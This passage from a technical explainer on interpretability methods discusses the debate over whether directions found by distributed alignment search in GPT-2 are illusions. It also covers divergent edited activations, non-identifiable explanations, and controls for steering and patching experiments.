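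The MLP has 3,072 neurons, but the matrix that reads them produces only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the neurons' activation space are unread. Every direction in the residual stream is read by some later component, so Makelov and colleagues counted a direction as read only if it could affect where the three name movers attend. The table shows the average share of the logit difference that each patch removed. A value above 100 per cent means that, on average, the wrong name has the higher logit after the patch.

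| What they patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Read part of that direction | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Unread part of that direction | 0% | 13.9% |

In the residual stream, the top three patches give similar results. In the MLP, patching along the trained direction removes nearly half the logit difference, but patching the entire activation slightly strengthens the right answer. A 100-dimensional subspace shows the same pattern, so the problem is not limited to single directions.

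Makelov and colleagues also computed what an MLP with random weights would have done in the same place. They trained a direction on its neurons and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than the direction in the real MLP did, so the effect does not depend on anything the MLP learned. They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

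Makelov and colleagues found a similar result for facts. They used DAS to find directions in the MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, and patching along these directions made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the unread part of each direction or patched the whole MLP. In layers 20 to 35, Meng and colleagues' fact-editing method was also close to an edit along one direction, and that edit had almost no effect without its unread part. This could explain why editing a fact can succeed in a layer where the model does not store it.

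### Whether this counts as an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop DAS, disagreed with this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that these directions are facts about the geometry of a network's representations, and that a method should be able to discover them.

Their main argument uses a small network from the original paper. It takes a number x, computes the hidden state (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃, which equals x. The output ignores h₁, h₂ is dormant because it is always 0, and h₃ carries the input to the output. Suppose x is 1 and the patch comes from a run in which x is 5. Patching h₃ changes the output to 5. Patching along the diagonal of h₁ and h₂ gives the state (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 5.

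Wu and colleagues then apply the test of removing the unread part to h₃, the direction both sides accept as correct. The output weights read only the (0, 0.4, 0.2) part of (0, 0, 1). Patching with this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject a correct explanation.

This counterexample depends on the length of the vector. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has length 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1 changes the hidden state to (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5 again. (Contrary to a footnote in the reply, rescaling does not increase the loss for this network.) The read part of the diagonal points the same way, so patching along it also gives 5. The test therefore accepts both the right direction and the suspicious one in this example. It provides useful evidence in GPT-2, but it cannot define an illusion.

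The reply's objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got an accuracy of about 4 per cent in the MLP and 70 per cent in the residual stream, and they regard the 4 per cent as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that one component can matter without changing the answer, because several components usually contribute to it. On their sentences, the average logit difference is about 3.3, so removing 46.7 per cent of it substantially lowers the odds for the right name, from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1, without changing the answer.

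Wu and colleagues also object that each direction for facts was trained and tested on the same pair of prompts. The search then only has to make the model return the source prompt's answer, which many directions could do. They would instead train each direction on many examples and test it on others. This is a fair criticism of the experiment as a test of DAS, but someone tracing a single token often has only one pair of prompts, so they also risk finding a direction that changes the output for the wrong reason.

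Neither group thinks that GPT-2 relies on the layer 8 MLP for the order of the names, and both find a direction for the order in the residual stream. They disagree about what the MLP's activations contain. Wu and colleagues say the activations carry hardly any information about the order, while Makelov and colleagues find that the unread part of the trained direction clearly separates the two orders. Despite this disagreement, a direction can affect the output even if the component it lies in passes little or none of the information to later layers in a normal run. The edit does favour the other name, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model gets the order of the names from this MLP. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might instead contain two signals that normally cancel, with the patch changing only one of them. They think this unlikely, since many MLPs would need such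 pairs, and even random weights produce the effect.

They recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything the model computes at a position passes through it. J-lens vectors avoid the simplest form of the problem because they give no weight to directions that later layers never use. They may still include a direction that later layers use only on other texts.

### Edited activations that the model never produces

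In the two-number example, no ordinary prompt produces the state (0, 1). Grant and colleagues call such activations divergent and show that patching individual numbers easily creates them. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Patching the second number from (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Such patches are certain to stay within the natural activations only if those activations fill a box aligned with the axes.

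Grant and colleagues also measured divergence for three methods used on real models: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a variant of DAS. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that the points in one set must travel to match another set. For all three methods, the distance between edited and natural activations was greater than a baseline distance measured using natural activations alone. They stress that this divergence does not by itself invalidate conclusions drawn with these methods.

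Their worked example shows how divergence can mislead. A state of four numbers (a, b, c, d) feeds three units:

- unit 1 computes max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- unit 2 computes max(0, b − 0.5)
- unit 3 computes max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network answers "A" if the sum of the units is above zero, and "B" otherwise. The edit adds the average A state minus the average B state, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

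| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Edited B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Edited B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The edit changes both answers to A. But for the state (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), the change comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive on every natural state. Moving that state to the nearest point between the two natural A states turns unit 3 off, and the answer goes back to B.

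An edit may also seem harmless until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, which becomes more likely as a context value rises. Without the edit, the network never produces C when this value is below 1, but with the edit it produces C whenever the value is above 0.75. A researcher who tested the edit only at values below 0.75 would miss this change.

An edited activation can diverge from those the model normally produces, and whether this matters depends on the claim. If the unusual part of the activation has no effect on later layers, it cannot affect a claim about the output, though it may affect a claim about an individual weight. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting divergence that can affect later layers, testing the edit in different contexts, and checking whether the edit activates units that are normally off.

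They also tested a remedy called the counterfactual latent loss. If an edit should produce a state with "ant" as the animal and "legs" as the question, the researcher averages natural activations from prompts that have both, then adds a penalty to DAS for edited activations far from that average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange accuracy. On an artificial task, training with only a version of this loss reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99 per cent either way. A smaller distance lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because even a small change can activate a dormant route.

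### Different explanations that pass the same tests

Even when edits stay close to natural activations, more than one explanation may remain. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, meaning that tests can single one out, and raises the problem that several incompatible explanations may pass. One premise is that researchers compare only a few of the many possible programs. They also usually estimate interchange accuracy from a random sample of inputs. The measure depends on different variables occupying separate activations, which may not happen when one neuron has several roles.

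For example, the network with the hidden state (x, 0, x) has two possible explanations, one in which h₃ carries the input and one in which the diagonal of h₁ and h₂ does. Patching either h₃ or the diagonal gives the predicted output for every pair of inputs. Makelov and colleagues show that in rotated coordinates the diagonal takes over the role of h₃, while one of the other two coordinates is unread and the other is dormant. Wu and colleagues compare this to writing x as x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways.

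Makelov and colleagues reply that real networks have meaningful boundaries. Attention heads and MLPs tend to do different kinds of work, so an explanation that mixes their activations is usually less natural. This argument helps researchers choose between explanations, but it relies on a judgement about which components are natural units, and they cannot confirm that judgement from the outputs alone.

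Better prompts resolve other ambiguities. Suppose one program stores the animal, and another stores only its class, arachnid or insect. Under both programs, exchanging the variable between the spider and anthill prompts should change 8 to 6. To tell them apart, the researcher can ask what the animal's home is called and exchange the variable between an ant and a bee. The answer should change from "nest" to "hive" if the variable stores the animal, but stay the same if it stores only the class.

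Sutter and colleagues (2025) raise a more general challenge. According to Grant and colleagues, they argue that any proposed program can match a network under certain assumptions, including a sufficiently powerful non-linear map between activations and variables. If every prompt leaves a different activation, such a map can use the activation to identify the prompt and compute any variable the program needs. After the exchange, it can look up an activation that leads to the predicted answer. The map itself has then carried out the program's computation, so perfect accuracy is not evidence of how the network computes.

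One response is to allow only linear maps, as DAS usually does. A linear map can combine and rescale numbers but cannot act as an arbitrary lookup table. However, the model may store some variables in a non-linear form, which the search will miss. Linear maps can also still overfit, which Makelov and colleagues found to be a real concern when they trained DAS on only a few names. A second response is to test on new prompts, where a map that has only memorised its training examples should fail.

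### Controls and measures of stability

A common control is to repeat the edit in a random direction, with the same size and at the same layers and positions. If the output changes just as much, the chosen concept does not explain the change. But this control is easy to pass, because a random edit mostly leaves the directions that later layers use unchanged. In a space with 768 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given direction is typically only about 0.04.

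Pushing towards an unrelated concept is a stricter control. If the direction was trained, the researcher can also repeat the search where there is nothing to find, as Makelov and colleagues did with random MLP weights. If that search also succeeds, the training procedure may be creating the effect.

A strength sweep measures the output as the edit grows from zero. The researcher should compare each strength with how much the activation normally varies along the edited direction. Grant and colleagues note that some experiments multiply a feature's value by up to 15. Ostrow and colleagues prove that directions selected by averaging Jacobians may account for arbitrarily little of the activations' variance, so for J-lens vectors, comparing the edit's size with that of the whole activation can mislead. Suppose an activation has a length of 100, and its component along the vector usually varies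 by about 1. An edit of 5 per cent of the activation's length then moves that component by five times its usual variation. An effect that appears only at such strengths may come from a dormant route.

The answer may also be easy to change. In the 2026 steering experiments by Komanduri and colleagues, pushing Gemma-3-12B's activations along a J-lens vector by an average of only 1.9 per cent of their length changed the model's wrong answers on PopQA. Changing such an answer is therefore weaker evidence for a particular hidden step, unless equally large pushes towards unrelated concepts do not change it.

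Answers that withstood larger pushes also tended to be more consistent when the model answered the same question ten times, although the strength of this relationship varied widely between models and datasets. After further training on texts about particular entities, newly correct answers became harder to change. But on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, even wrong answers withstood relatively large pushes. The measure shows how hard an answer is to change, not whether the answer is true or whether the edited vector normally helps produce it.

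### Signs of a sound result

If an intervention produces the specific answer the researcher predicted, that rules out most crude damage. But the intervention may still have worked through a dormant route, as when the two-number patch produced "8" and the directions trained on single facts made GPT-2 XL name the intended city.

A sound edit should also change other answers that depend on the concept and leave unrelated answers alone. Swapping "France" for "China" in Gemma failed this test because it changed the model's answer for the capital of Germany. The test is stricter when the source prompt asks a different question from the target prompt. If the source asks for an ant's class and the target asks how many legs a spider has, the edit should produce "6". Producing "insect" would suggest that the edit only copies the source's answer.

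Checking whether different methods agreed would have exposed the MLP direction in GPT-2 as an illusion, because patching the whole MLP did not have the same effect. The methods did agree in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues computed a separate direction there from the gradient of the name movers' attention, without training it to change the answer. It had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction from DAS, and patching along it removed 111.5 per cent of the logit difference. Methods can also disagree when there is no illusion, because self-repair can hide the effect of removing a component that normally matters.

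Transfer to new prompts helps to rule out memorisation, but it is not enough to validate a direction, because the MLP direction also worked on names, places and sentence templates that were not in its training data. Poor transfer can still be a sign of unnatural edits. In 30 runs on Grant and colleagues' artificial task, divergence during training accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy on a new set of classes, and runs with more divergence did worse. For the spider prompt, a direction found with "the animal that spins webs" should also work for "the animal that frightened Little Miss Muffet", which requires the same hidden step but shares almost none of the wording.
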